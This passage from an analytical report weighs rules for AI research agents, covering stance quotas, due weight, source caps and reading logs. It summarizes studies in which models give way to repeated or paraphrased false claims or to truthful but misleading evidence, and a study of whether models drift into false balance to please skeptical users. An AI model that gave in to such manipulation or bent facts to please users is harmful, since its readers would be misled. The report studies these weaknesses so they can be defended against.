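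A report's slant matters less if readers forget the report by the next day. In *Dynamic Persuasion*, Baum, Berinsky and colleagues (2025) tested whether the effect of slanted news lasts, using material in the style of Fox News, which leans conservative, and MSNBC, which leans liberal. In two of their three experiments, people read articles or watched a clip for or against breaking up big technology companies, while a control group saw material about food. Everyone then said which of nine companies the government should break up, and answered again about a week later. The table shows how many more or fewer companies those who saw the slanted material chose than the control group.

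| Material | Immediately | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| Fox articles | −0.21 | About zero |
| MSNBC articles | +0.17 | +0.24 |
| Fox video | −0.31 | −0.11 |
| MSNBC video | +0.49 | +0.23 |

The effects of MSNBC's material were still statistically significant after a week, but those of Fox's were not. On a broader measure of attitudes toward technology companies, none of the four effects was significant after a week. In the remaining experiment, on legalizing marijuana, the effect of a Fox article lasted, while an MSNBC article had no clear effect. So a short article can have an effect that lasts a week, but these results don't let us predict which ones will. Many people also dropped out, and only 38% of those who read the technology articles came back for the second survey.

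An analyst might commission a report from the same agent every week, so it would be useful to know whether the effects of repeated exposure add up. Baum and colleagues tried to measure this but concluded that it would take an unrealistic number of people. For Fox, they estimated that even if a second article were as persuasive as the first, they would need about 12,000 participants for the simplest design and 36,000 for the fullest. Researchers can give a model a second book and, if they don't like the design, start again from scratch, which they can't do with people.

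In earlier work, de Benedictis-Kessner, Baum and colleagues found that partisan media can polarize both regular viewers and people who would not normally watch it, but that media from the other side may reduce existing polarization.

### Which of these findings apply to an agent's report?

The search studies are the closest match to how people use a research agent. Someone who asks an agent a question wants to know the answer, reads one text and probably does little checking. This is much more like asking the chatbots that Leung and Urminsky built than scrolling past a few political posts a day, so the Facebook result is weak evidence that balance in a report would make no difference.

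The experiment is better evidence of what to expect for a topic like gun control. A reader with a firm position probably won't abandon it after one balanced report, though they may revise a factual belief, such as how permit laws affect suicide rates. The experiment also shows a problem with rules based on sources. When an algorithm removes partisan sources from one side, neutral or irrelevant material may take their place. An agent that cut its reading of gun-rights groups could end up with more police statistics and no more arguments for gun control.

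Unlike the material in these experiments, reports are long, cite sources, and look like the work of someone who has studied the question. People may therefore trust them more than a page of search results. If so, both the benefits and the harms of balance would be larger.

### When balance hides agreement

Balanced material can mislead readers when the two sides don't have equal support. Dixon and Clarke (2013), in *Heightening Uncertainty Around Certain Science*, gave 327 people news articles about the discredited claim that vaccines cause autism. The articles contained claims both for and against a link, only claims against it, only claims for it, or something unrelated. People who read both sides were less certain that vaccines don't cause autism, and more likely to believe that experts were divided.

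Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, gave every participant the exact numbers of experts. Missing information therefore can't explain that study's results, though it might explain the earlier ones, since those articles gave readers no count of experts.

In Koehler's first experiment, participants saw how many critics had given a film a positive, mixed or negative review, and estimated its overall score out of 100 on a review website. Critics agreed that half of the films were good and were divided on the other half. One group of participants saw only the counts. Another group also read an excerpt from the most positive review and one from the most negative, and knew how Koehler had picked them. In three versions of the experiment, with about 200 to 300 people each, the excerpts made participants worse at telling the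 two kinds of film apart. The effects were 0.29, 0.35 and 0.59 standard deviations. The effect was largest in the version where participants had to rate each excerpt, and so had to read it.

These effects were modest in practical terms. The excerpts lowered the average estimate for a good film from 90.0 to 88.4 in the first version and from 88.9 to 84.0 in the third. They had a much stronger effect on how much the critics seemed to disagree. People who had read the best and worst reviews rated the critics' agreement about one standard deviation lower than those who saw only the counts.

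The second study used material closer to what an agent reports on. Koehler took four statements from a panel of leading American economists and showed each of 393 people one statement, along with the panel's answers.

| Statement | Agreed (%) | Uncertain (%) | Disagreed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A carbon tax cuts emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules | 93 | 5 | 2 |
| Letting taxis charge more at busy times benefits consumers | 86 | 10 | 4 |
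| Automation is a central reason for stagnant wages | 40 | 35 | 24 |
| A higher minimum wage makes it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs | 38 | 27 | 36 |

Some participants also read one comment from an economist who agreed and one from an economist who disagreed. On the first two statements, the comments made people think the economists agreed less, and made them less willing to say that the economists agreed enough to guide government policy. On the last two, the comments made little difference to how much people thought the economists agreed, presumably because the economists really were split.

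The effect was again fairly small. The comments' effect depended on whether the experts agreed, and this interaction accounted for about 3% of the variation in perceived agreement. When Koehler asked people to predict how many of 20 more economists would agree, the comments had no clear effect. People could evidently use the numbers when asked for a number, but the comments distorted their general impression, which may be what they remember.

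False balance is a real effect, but quoting a dissenter doesn't always produce it. Koehler describes a study in which a dissenting expert's comment had no reliable effect on how certain the science seemed to people. In another study, conflicting articles increased perceived uncertainty on one issue and reduced it on a second.

### Can a statement about the evidence repair the harm?

A weight-of-evidence statement tells readers where most of the evidence or expert opinion lies. Imundo and Rapp (2021) tested one in three experiments on climate change. Reading a contrarian view lowered people's estimates of expert agreement, whether or not the contrarian was an expert, and even when the view of most scientists appeared beside it. But people who then read a statement about the broader consensus showed no such drop, and some of their beliefs moved closer to the evidence. According to *The dangers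 of balanced climate change reporting*, published by Rapp's university, Northwestern, the statement reduced the weight people gave to climate change deniers. The researchers suggest that journalists use such statements to include fringe voices without making a settled question look open.

This seems to contradict Koehler, whose readers had precise counts and were still misled, but the two experiments tested different things. Koehler compared numbers plus comments with numbers alone and found that the comments lowered perceived agreement. No group read the comments without the numbers, so the study can't show how much the numbers helped. Imundo and Rapp found that a statement can raise perceived agreement enough to offset a contrarian argument. Both findings can be true if the statement raises perceived agreement and the conflicting views lower it.

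The form of the statement probably matters too. Koehler cites earlier research in which vague wording, such as calling an expert's opinion a minority view, only partly reduced the harm. Numbers worked better when shown with a photograph of scientists from the majority. An agent could apply this by describing several of the majority's studies in some detail, instead of giving a percentage and then two paragraphs on a colorful dissenter.

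A statement of consensus can also change beliefs on its own. In a randomized experiment, van der Linden, Clarke and Maibach told some people how many medical scientists agree that vaccines are safe. *Highlighting consensus among medical scientists increases public support for vaccines* reports that these people estimated scientific agreement at 90% on average, compared with 84% in the control group. They also believed less strongly in a link between vaccines and autism (2.15 against 3.07). But the control group had only 43 people, so the size of these effects is uncertain.

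### Ninety studies against ten

A stance quota can skew a reader's estimate of what the evidence shows. Suppose there are 100 sound studies of a law, of which 90 find that it reduces homicides and 10 find that it doesn't. An agent with room for ten studies and a 50:50 quota shows the reader five from each group. That is one in 18 of the majority's studies and one in two of the minority's, so each minority study was nine times as likely to appear as each majority study.

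A reader who doesn't know about the quota may take the ten studies for a fair sample and conclude that research is evenly split. If the agent had drawn ten studies at random, the chance of getting five from each group would have been

*P* = C(90, 5) × C(10, 5) / C(100, 10) ≈ 0.0006,

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* studies from *n*. That is about one in 1,600. Without the quota, the reader would almost never have seen this picture of the field.

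A reader who knows about the quota is only slightly better off. Any field with at least five studies on each side would yield the same five and five, so the reader can't learn from the split how the evidence divides. The ratio in the odds formula for judging a partisan book is exactly 1 here. The reader would have to ignore the split completely and judge only the studies. Koehler's readers failed to ignore the split in their excerpts, even though they knew how the excerpts had been chosen.

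The agent could instead show nine studies from the majority and one from the minority. This gives an accurate impression of the totals, and Koehler suggests that comments in proportion to expert opinion might reduce the distortion. But a single study is a poor basis for judging the minority's case, and it may not be the best of the ten. A third option is to keep five studies from each side but state the true count first, for example, "90 of 100 sound studies find a reduction; here are the strongest five on each side." This gives the reader both the arguments and the proportions. Imundo and Rapp's evidence suggests that the count would undo much of the harm, though Koehler's suggests that it probably wouldn't undo all of it.

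### Due weight

The established alternative to equal space is due weight, the standard that Wikipedia's editors are supposed to follow. According to an essay on the site, *Don't "teach the controversy"*, sources from and about a field will describe any genuine controversy in it as one. When sources conflict but don't describe a controversy, the essay says editors should note the disagreement and discuss how much weight each source deserves.

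British broadcasting has a similar idea, called due impartiality. The BBC's guidance defines it as impartiality that is adequate and appropriate to the output, given its subject, the audience's likely expectations and how the program describes itself. *Section 2 Impartiality* of the 2025 guidelines states that "false equivalence does not achieve impartiality". Minority views, or views with less evidence, need not get similar prominence to the rest. This doesn't justify leaving them out, and an earlier version of the guidelines warned that omitting an important perspective could damage the BBC's reputation for impartiality.

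Under due weight, the agent would report that the invented law probably reduces homicides, explain why most researchers think so, and give the dissenting studies a paragraph. A user could also ask for the best case against the law, as long as the report was clearly labeled as that, whereas a fixed quota would forbid such a report.

Unlike due weight, a fixed quota of two sides per report also gives an industry good reason to pay for a second side when the evidence is against it. The clearer that evidence is, the more the industry gains from a second side, because the report would otherwise contain only unfavorable findings.

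### Who decides what is settled?

Wikipedia's editors debate publicly how much support each view has, and the BBC's editors decide this themselves but answer to a regulator. A research agent would usually decide alone, based on whatever its searches found. If the user's wording has skewed those searches, the agent may mistake the majority view in its documents for the majority view in the field. It would then write a slanted report and present the proportions as fair.

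The agent would do better to take the proportions from outside its own reading, such as from a systematic review like RAND's or a survey of experts. These help only if people accept whoever compiled them. Smart and colleagues found that gun-policy experts fall into two camps, so the balance of opinion in any panel will depend on which experts are invited.

Counting studies can also mislead. In the invented example, suppose that the 90 studies covered 100 people each and the 10 dissenting ones covered 5,000 each. The majority would have 90% of the studies but only about 15% of the participants. Or the 90 might all analyze the same few datasets. Due weight therefore requires judging the quality of the evidence, not just counting studies.

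Public organizations find this hard even with experienced staff. Broadcast's *Corporation places much-debated topic ahead of accuracy in refreshed guidelines* reported that the BBC's 2025 guidelines made impartiality its first priority. The magazine Documentary asked whose perception of bias would count, and whether the BBC could avoid every such perception. An AI company that judged its agent by complaints would face the same problem, and might drift back toward giving both sides equal space simply because that policy is the easiest to defend to them.

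### When the consensus is wrong or disputed

Due weight can mislead readers when most of the sources it follows are wrong. For much of the twentieth century, doctors mostly blamed stress and stomach acid for ulcers. In the 1980s Barry Marshall and Robin Warren showed that a bacterium causes many of them, but most specialists took years to accept this. An agent following due weight in 1985 would have given the bacterial explanation very little space.

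Equal quotas would have helped Marshall and Warren, but they would also have helped every mistaken minority, and most small minorities on well-studied scientific questions are probably mistaken. It seems better to keep coverage proportional and protect dissenters in other ways. The agent can state their best argument accurately, say what evidence would show that they are right, and check whether recent studies increasingly support them, since six new studies out of 100 that all contradict an older majority deserve more than 6% of the attention.

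Experts may also disagree about whether a consensus exists. Koehler's economists split almost evenly on whether a higher minimum wage makes jobs harder to find, yet one who disagreed with this claim wrote that the evidence "now pretty decisively shows no employment effect". An agent that relied on this economist alone would treat as settled a question that divided the panel. An honest report would say that economists disagree about both the effect on jobs and how settled the evidence is.

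### Values have no correct proportions

Due weight doesn't work when the dispute is about values. Reliable sources can show how many people think gun ownership is a basic right, but not whether it is one. Even if 60% of a country favored stricter gun laws, the case for them wouldn't necessarily deserve 60% of a report. If space followed public opinion, the right share would change with every poll and at every border. The BBC faces a version of this problem within the UK, and its guidelines ask staff to recognize that the main strands of argument differ between the country's nations and regions. Equal space is still a reasonable default for questions about values, but it is only a convention.

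Many public questions mix the two kinds of dispute. Duck of Minerva's *Can the news ever be impartial?* argues that the BBC created a false equivalence before the 2016 vote on leaving the European Union, by implying that there were sound economic reasons on both sides when few economists thought so. But voters could accept the economists' forecast and still vote to leave, because they were also deciding how much economic costs mattered to them compared with national control over laws and borders. A good report would have given the economists' view due weight and given people with either priority an equal hearing.

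### Do models retreat into false balance when users are skeptical?

Even without a rule requiring balance, a model might produce false balance to please a user who doubts the science. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (Cheon, July 2026) tested this on three small open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral 7B). The models gave 135,000 answers about climate change, vaccine safety and evolution. Some questions asked for established facts, and others stated a common myth as the user's own belief. The user's tone also varied between neutral, concerned, mildly skeptical and strongly skeptical.

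None of the models shifted to false balance on climate change. Cheon counted phrases that assert a consensus, hedge, or present two sides as comparable. When the user was strongly skeptical, Llama's rate of asserting the consensus almost tripled, from 0.066 to 0.185. Qwen's rose less and its tone softened, while Mistral's hardly changed. Phrase counts can mislead, so another model compared pairs of Llama's answers. It judged the answer to the skeptic more assertive in 63.6% of pairs.

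Vaccines were a partial exception. Llama asserted the facts slightly more firmly to skeptics, but it rebutted vaccine myths less firmly (a change of −0.050, compared with +0.133 on climate). Qwen didn't show this weakness. Longer conversations also changed the results. Over five turns of growing skepticism about climate change, Llama's average assertiveness barely moved, but its statements of established facts weakened by 0.38 points and its rebuttals of myths strengthened by 0.50. Qwen became less assertive overall, and Mistral became more so.

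Cheon explains Mistral's steadiness using the models' internal activity. From this activity, a simple classifier could tell whether the user was neutral or strongly skeptical with 100% accuracy for Llama and Qwen, but only 72% for Mistral. Cheon concludes that Mistral stayed steady because it largely failed to register the skepticism. This slightly overstates the evidence, since 72% is still well above chance and Mistral did respond once the pressure continued.

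The models Cheon tested are far smaller than the ones behind current research agents, and they answered from what they had learned in training. A research agent also searches for documents, and the agents that Xiao and Yu tested often looked for ones that supported the user's wrong guess. A skeptic could therefore get a slanted report from a model that would have defended the consensus if asked directly. A 50:50 quota on vaccine safety would put anti-vaccine documents in the agent's context whatever the user believed. Cheon's experiment included no such documents, so it can't show whether the models would still have defended the consensus after reading them.

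## Would a cap on any one source help?

A stance quota fixes how much an agent reads from each side, but one prolific publisher could still fill a side's whole share. A source cap would prevent that. The main evidence for a cap comes from experiments in which models gave a claim more weight because they saw it twice, but none of those experiments applied a cap to a research agent. How much a cap would help also depends on what it counts, because the same reading list can meet a cap on documents and exceed a cap on words.

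### When repetition beats a better source

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open-weight models conflicting facts about invented people, buildings, events and other things. Each question came with two tables that differed in one detail, such as a person's nationality, and the model had to choose between the two values. The researchers first named no sources, then attributed each table to an invented government agency, newspaper, private individual or social media user. They measured a model's preference for the source of table *A* as

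*SP* = *P*(*A* | *sources named*) − *P*(*A* | *no sources named*),

averaged over 7,440 pairs of tables in both orders. Because everything was invented, the models couldn't rely on what they had learned in training about the facts or the sources.

Eleven of the 13 models preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual, and governments ranked first overall, followed by newspapers. The researchers then set a government agency against social media users and strengthened the users' side in different ways.

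| What supported the social media version | Average change in preference (points) |
|---|---|
| Two identical tables from two users | 33.90 |
| One table naming both users | 6.17 |
| Two identical tables from one user | 30.04 |

The models responded mainly to repeated text and hardly at all to the number of people behind it. When a single table was attributed to two users, the models still preferred the agency, even though the users outnumbered it. When the table appeared twice, all 13 models switched to the social media version, even if the same user had supplied both copies. Attributing the repeated table to a second user added only about four points to its effect.

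A cap on each account would remove the second copy if one user had posted both, but it would not remove identical tables posted by two users, which had a slightly larger effect.

The test may overstate the danger for current research agents. The largest models tested had 72 billion parameters, and every model had to answer immediately, without reasoning. Gemma 3 4B initially preferred governments to social media by only 3.4 points, so its preference was easy to reverse. Stronger models may also be harder to sway with exact copies. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) gave models false claims about invented people, in either one report or three identical reports from different outlets. With three reports instead of one, the share of false claims accepted rose from 6% to 71% for Llama 3.2 3B, from 21% to 90% for phi4, and from 64% to 76% for Gemini 2.5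 Pro, though the last increase could be chance. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise reports that most models discount exact repetition to some degree. But Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted every false claim when the three reports used different wording, so rewritten copies may sway a model that exact copies don't.

Schuster and colleagues also tried to train the bias out of Gemma 3 4B. They made two copies of the model. The "teacher" stayed fixed and answered each question without any repetition. They then adjusted the "student" to give the teacher's answers whether or not a table appeared twice, by minimizing

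*loss* = 0.2 × *D*(*teacher*, *student without repetition*) + 0.8 × *D*(*teacher*, *student with repetition*),

where *D* measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. They combined this training with an instruction to consider the sources' credibility. When a government agency faced a table with no source, the effect of repetition fell by 79.2%, from 45.9 to 9.55 points. The model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the agency. An instruction to consider credibility and ignore repetition, without the training, usually wasn't enough.

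The researchers tried this training only on this small model. If it also works on larger ones, developers will have less need for a cap. However, the training also teaches the student to keep the teacher's ranking of sources, even if that ranking is poor.

### One book and nine articles

Suppose an agent reads an 80,000-word book and nine articles of 1,000 words each, all from different publishers. A standard measure of concentration is the sum of squared shares:

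*H* = *s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *sₙ*²

Here *sᵢ* is the share of the reading that comes from source *i*. *H* is 1 if everything comes from one source and 1/*n* if *n* sources supply equal amounts.

| | Counting documents | Counting words |
|---|---|---|
| Book's share | 10% | about 90% |
| Each article's share | 10% | about 1.1% |
| *H* | 0.10 | 0.81 |
| Equivalent number of equal sources (1/*H*) | 10 | 1.2 |

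The agent's reading is perfectly even when measured by documents, but almost all of it comes from the book when measured by words. *H* suits a cap better than the Gini index, which researchers use to measure citation concentration, because *H* falls when an agent adds small sources. If an agent cites two outlets ten times each and then cites eight others once each, *H* falls from 0.50 to 0.27, while the Gini index rises.

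A 30% cap on documents would let the agent read the whole book. Under a cap on words, the most it could read is

*b* = *w* × *c* / (1 − *c*) = 9,000 × 0.3 / 0.7 ≈ 3,860 words,

where *c* is the cap and *w* is the number of words from all other sources. That is under 5% of the book, perhaps its introduction. To read all of it, the agent would need about 187,000 words from elsewhere, or 178 more articles.

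Reading less of the book might not reduce its influence proportionally. Even a few sentences on the right topic can change a model's answer, so which 3,860 words the agent reads may matter more than the total.

The number of records also matters. In *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026) measured how likely four small open models were to choose the answer that a source supported. Expanding one record from 40 words to 160 raised that probability by 3 to 30 percentage points, and splitting the same 160 words into four records raised it by another 10 to 33. Extra headings and labels may explain some of the second effect, because splitting added only 1 to 13 points when both versions had the same formatting. When the records promoted an invented product, however, splitting them made one of the four models less likely to choose it.

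An agent could therefore obey a cap on words and still give one source extra weight by reading it in pieces. A search tool might cause this by accident if it returned the book as 20 separate chapters, which would raise the book's share of the documents from 10% to 69%. A rule that limited both words and documents would be harder to evade, but agents would also find it harder to follow.

### What counts as one source?

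The easiest way to apply a cap is to count websites, but many websites publish the same material. Metales and colleagues searched 200,000 English-language news articles from 2017 to 2019 and found that 18.9% had a near-copy at another outlet. The true figure is probably higher, because they sampled only about 28% of the collection, which would have left out many matching articles. An AI assistant drafted classifications for 150 of the matching pairs, and two of the researchers partly checked them. The last column below is a suggestion for how a cap could treat each case.

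| Why the articles matched | Pairs | What a cap would have to count |
|---|---|---|
| Same news agency story | 52 | The agency |
| Sharing between titles with one owner | 40 | The title that produced the story |
| Other syndicated material | 22 | The original publisher |
| Same press release | 8 | The organization that issued it |
| Republished by another outlet | 1 | The original outlet |
| False match, such as a shared login page | 27 | Nothing |

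A cap on outlets would treat each of the 123 genuine pairs as two sources. A cap on Reuters' own site would also miss the Reuters stories that an agent reads in newspapers. An outlet cap might also target repetition by one outlet, which is less persuasive than repetition across several. Llama 3.2 accepted none of the false claims when all three copies came from one outlet, compared with 71% when they came from three. For phi4, the figures were 62% and 90%.

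A cap on owners could be too strict, because two newspapers with the same owner may each send a reporter to the same event. Liu and colleagues point out that whether two articles are independent depends on the claim. Two local papers might take their homicide figures from one police report but interview different gun owners. Treating the papers as two sources counts the figures twice, while treating them as one may leave out an interview.

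Sites can also rely on the same evidence without sharing any text. In *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*, Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026) audited 256 answers from Yuanbao, a search assistant from the Chinese company Tencent. All the answers had passed a check for correctness, yet 85 (33.2%) cited several pages that traced back to the same origin, which the researchers call an "evidence root". A user who saw three citations might reasonably think three independent sources had confirmed the claim. The audit covered only one service, so other assistants may do better or worse.

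AI-written pages make this harder because a model can reword an article in seconds. Metales and colleagues' text-matching method found 92% of lightly edited reprints but none of 600 rewrites by three models. They then compared the names, dates, numbers and quotations in each pair of articles, because a rewrite keeps most of these, while a second reporter usually adds new ones. This method caught 81% to 91% of the rewrites and wrongly flagged one of 100 independent reports. When they told phi4 to invent extra details, it still caught 74% of that model's rewrites. But it recognized only 17% of real news pairs that drew on the same source, apparently because journalists add their own material.

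Liu and colleagues prove that when the same texts could have come from one origin or several, no method that looks only at the text can always tell which. An agent would also need bylines, agency credits and ownership records, which some publishers have good reason to hide.

### Removing copies and tracing origins

Removing duplicates is a more modest rule than a cap. It limits how often an agent reads the same thing, but not how much it reads from one source, so the agent could still read the whole book. Removing exact copies should take little computation. *Byte-Exact Deduplication in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) explains that search systems often return identical passages because the same text is stored under several document names.

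Extra copies of a document seem to add little value. *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* (Ross, Koopman and colleagues, 2026) tested small models on questions about invented events. Giving the models extra copies or paraphrases of a document didn't significantly improve their answers, but adding documents of other kinds, such as a blog post alongside a news report, improved correctness by 17% to 47%. The questions were simple, though, with undisputed answers that every document contained.

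Metales and colleagues tested whether removing copies of reports protects models from false claims. They simulated a stream of news reports and had models judge which claims to accept. Showing the models only one report from each group of copies reduced the share of copied false claims they accepted by 10 to 24 percentage points, depending on the model. The share of true claims they accepted fell by at most 4.2 points on average.

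They then ran their detectors on 15,084 real articles with claims inserted. Before the copies were removed, phi4 accepted 57% to 67% of the false claims. Afterward, it accepted 9% of those spread by exact copies, 14% of those spread by rewrites, and 34% of those spread by rewrites with invented details. Removing the copies also lowered the share of true claims accepted, by only 2.4 points for phi4 but by 10 points for Llama 3.2.

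Removing only exact copies would leave a serious gap, because paraphrases of one document can also change a model's answers. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (Naphade, 2026) collected 1,635 controversial questions and gave four models documents that opposed their initial answers. Paraphrases of a single document reversed 70% to 77% of the answers, while different documents reversed 63% to 68%. However, when an answer changed, it took an average of 1.7 to 2.2 paraphrases, compared with 1.3 to 1.5 different documents. The results therefore show that a model may accept many versions of one argument as support, but not that a paraphrase is more persuasive than a new document.

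Schuster and colleagues add that it would be a mistake to delete duplicates without regard to their source. If a government agency and an anonymous account publish the same figure, an agent that keeps only the anonymous copy loses a good reason to believe the figure. The agent should keep one copy of the text and list everyone who published it.

Tracing claims to their origin would deal with more of these cases, because it groups documents by where their evidence came from, whatever their wording or publisher. It can also keep the new material in each document, but it is hard to do accurately. In the Yuanbao study, Zhao and colleagues trained a small model to grade answers on a seven-level scale that covers citations, independence of sources and handling of conflicts. It gave the correct grade in 83.9% of test cases. When they used it to train another model, the average grade that an independent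 judge gave that model rose from 2.83 to 4.19. This suggests that agents can learn to use sources better, but a grader that is wrong about one time in six is a weak basis for enforcing a legal rule.

Telling a model that its sources share an origin doesn't guarantee a sensible response. When given a note that all the reports were reprints of one wire story, Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected every false claim about invented people, but also the true ones. Llama 3.2 and phi4 mostly ignored the note. *What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) also found that a model's ability to identify where evidence comes from is separate from whether that information affects its judgment. Grouping the documents by origin before the model reads them is probably safer.

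### How much is a second report worth?

A strict cap treats everything beyond the limit as worthless, but a second report from the same source often adds something. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, cite a formula for measurements whose errors follow a normal distribution with equal variance. If the errors of *k* reports have correlation *ρ*, together they are worth

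*k* / [1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*]

independent reports. Five articles from one research group are worth five if their errors are unrelated and one if they are copies. With a correlation of 0.5 they are worth about 1.7, and no number of further articles would bring the total above 2. This suggests giving each additional report less weight, instead of setting a point at which an agent must stop reading.

Shao and colleagues tested what happens when a model counts each source only once. The model had to estimate the probability that a hidden value was 1, using three reports from each of two sources. Each report was right 65% of the time. Suppose 0 and 1 are equally likely beforehand and all six reports give 1. If the reports err independently, the odds that the value is 1 are (0.65/0.35)⁶, or about 41 to 1, a probability of 98%. If each source's second and third reports only repeat its first, there are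 only two independent reports, and the probability is 78%. Counting each source once gives 78% in both cases.

When the reports erred independently, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol were almost exactly right without the instruction to count each source once. When given the instruction, they followed it perfectly, and their mean squared error rose by 0.044, equivalent to a typical error of about 21 percentage points. The same instruction helped Claude Haiku 5.5 when the later reports were only repeats, because the model had been giving the repeats too much weight. The researchers told the models how strongly the reports depended on one another. A research agent has to guess this, so it may overcount more often, but a rule to always count each source once would sometimes make a good model less accurate.

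### When the best source is the only one

For some questions, one source is better than all the others. The authority on what a permit law requires or what a court decided is the text of the law or judgment itself. A cap would make an agent spend most of its reading on other people's summaries. It could also penalize an agent for relying on RAND's review of gun laws, which comes from one publisher but draws on 207 studies. An agent that read a few of those studies separately would look better under the cap but might know less about the evidence.

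A cap also makes no sense when a user asks what one book argues. The rule could exempt such requests, and primary sources in general, but the exemption could easily be applied too broadly. A gun-rights group's press releases are primary sources on what the group believes, and a user could ask what it believes when they want to know whether its claims are true.

Agents could also meet a cap by padding their reading. In the book example, reading 178 more articles would make the whole book permissible, even if none of them were good. Extra documents may worsen performance even when the total length stays the same. *More Documents, Same Length* (2025) reports that almost all the models it tested did better with fewer documents, by 5% to 10% on average. Those models date from 2024, and newer ones may handle extra documents better. Ross and colleagues found gains from variety, but their documents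 all contained the answer, which padding often wouldn't.

Even without padding, a cap doesn't specify what should replace the material it excludes. In the Facebook experiment, most of the material that replaced like-minded sources came from sources on neither side. An agent that reached its limit on one gun-rights group might turn to another. If it took equal amounts from ten such groups, *H* would be 0.10, the lowest possible value for ten sources, even though everything it read would favor the same side.

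A cap also wouldn't catch slant built from accurate items spread across many accounts, each supplying only a tiny share of the reading. Hu, He and colleagues (2026) found in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* that agents often accept unsupported conclusions from items that are each true.

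## What would a record of an agent's reading show, and whom could it expose?

A full reading record would let an inspector check whether an agent had followed a stance quota or a source cap, and often find where a slant came from. It wouldn't prove that any particular page changed the answer. It would also reveal a lot about the user, and recent court orders show that an AI company can't guarantee that such records will stay private.

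### What should the record contain?

The table sketches a record for an invented report on permit laws.

| Field | Example entry | What an inspector could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Search wording | "permit laws fail to cut homicides" | Whether the query assumed an answer |
| Results returned | Ten titles and snippets, in order | What the agent could have opened |
| Pages opened | Results 1, 2 and 5; a paywall blocked result 3 | Whether the agent passed over a page or couldn't read it |
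| Version and time | Copy saved at 9:04 on May 12 | What the page said that day |
| Words placed in context | 1,150 of a study's 9,000 words | How much each side and each source supplied |
| Notes kept | "Homicides fell 11%" | Whether the note dropped the margin of error |
| Claims supported | The report's fourth claim rests on page 6 of the study | What evidence the agent offers for the claim |

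The record should also include the user's request, any rewritten version of it, and the model's name and settings. Without the request, an inspector who found a slanted query couldn't tell whether the slant came from the user or the agent.

Saving a copy of every page takes space and may raise copyright problems. The record could instead store a fingerprint of each page, which is a short code calculated from the text that changes if even one character does. A fingerprint can confirm that a copy matches what the agent read, but it can't recover a page that has disappeared.

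The links between claims and pages are the hardest part to get right. Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *From Fluent to Verifiable*, argue that ordinary logs list an agent's queries, papers and code without showing which evidence supports which claim. They want a record that links each claim to its evidence, including conflicting evidence. These links would save inspectors a lot of work. GPT-5's deep-research reports averaged 142 statements in the audit of finished products. If an agent had read 60 pages for a report of that length, an inspector without links would face 8,520 possible pairs of statement and page.

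Most of this is already technically possible. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes an agent whose records include every request to a model, every response, and each claim with its evidence. The records are append-only, so new entries never replace old ones.

Who writes the record also matters, because an agent that keeps its own may leave things out. *K-Dense BYOK* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes a free research assistant that keeps two records. The agent writes a notebook of its hypotheses and decisions, and the application separately logs what the agent does. The agent has no tool that can change this log. An inspector can compare the notebook with the log, but the log still has gaps. For example, when a user puts a question to a panel of several models, the application doesn't show which sources the panel consulted.

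### Same citations, different reading

Suppose two agents write reports on permit laws and cite the same four documents: a review (2,000 words), the text of a law (1,000), a study that finds fewer homicides (1,500) and a critique of that study (1,500). Each agent also reads eight 1,000-word documents that it doesn't cite. Agent A's come from eight publishers, and half of them favor permit laws. Agent B's are all briefings against permit laws from one gun-rights group.

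| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Words from cited documents | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| Uncited words for permit laws | 4,000 | 0 |
| Uncited words against permit laws | 4,000 | 8,000 |
| Share in favor, among words that take a side | 50% | 14% |
| Largest single source's share of all words | 14% | 57% |

Agent A would meet a 40% minimum for each side. Agent B would fall short of it and also break a 30% cap on any one source. A reader couldn't detect either breach from the citations. If B's report gave the critique more space, the reader might reasonably assume the critique deserved it.

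The record would also help B's developer fix the problem. If articles in favor of permit laws appeared in the search results and B didn't open them, the fault is in how B picks pages. If they never appeared, the developer should look at the queries or the search engine. Xiao and Yu could trace errors through these stages because they had written all the documents themselves, and a good record would let developers do the same on the open web.

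Someone who repeated B's searches a month later would probably get different pages. With the saved text, an inspector could skip the searches and give the model the same context again. Rasheed and colleagues warn that a model may make different choices on a second run, so the inspector would need to run it many times. The company would also have to keep the old model available.

### What do systematic reviewers report?

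Systematic reviewers, who try to find all the studies on a question by a stated method, are already supposed to document their searches. Rethlefsen, Kirtley and colleagues (2021) provide a 16-item checklist for this, *PRISMA-S*. They collected 405 possible items from 61 sources and narrowed them through expert surveys, a conference and public comment.

Under the checklist, reviewers name every database and website they searched and paste in each search exactly as they ran it. They also give dates and the number of records they found, justify any limits and explain how they removed duplicates. For web searches, they should say whether they tried to avoid personalized results and whether they stopped at a set number, such as the first 20.

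The checklist governs only how reviewers report a search, so they can follow it and still search badly. A rule requiring reading records would have the same limitation. An agent could search only for arguments against permit laws and still comply, as long as its record showed those searches.

An agent's record needs to show which paragraphs it read and what notes it took, which PRISMA-S doesn't ask reviewers to log. But software can log these details automatically, and people often fail to report even the basics. Rethlefsen and colleagues note that an earlier, more general checklist had only three items on searching, and that compliance with them was low. Even among reviews with librarians as co-authors, only 64% had reproducible searches.

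In a 2025 joint statement, Cochrane and three other organizations that support systematic reviews said that reviewers remain responsible for their work and should report any AI use that makes or suggests judgments. Deciding which studies to read is surely such a judgment. But a reviewer who uses a commercial agent can report only what the product reveals.

### What do current products reveal?

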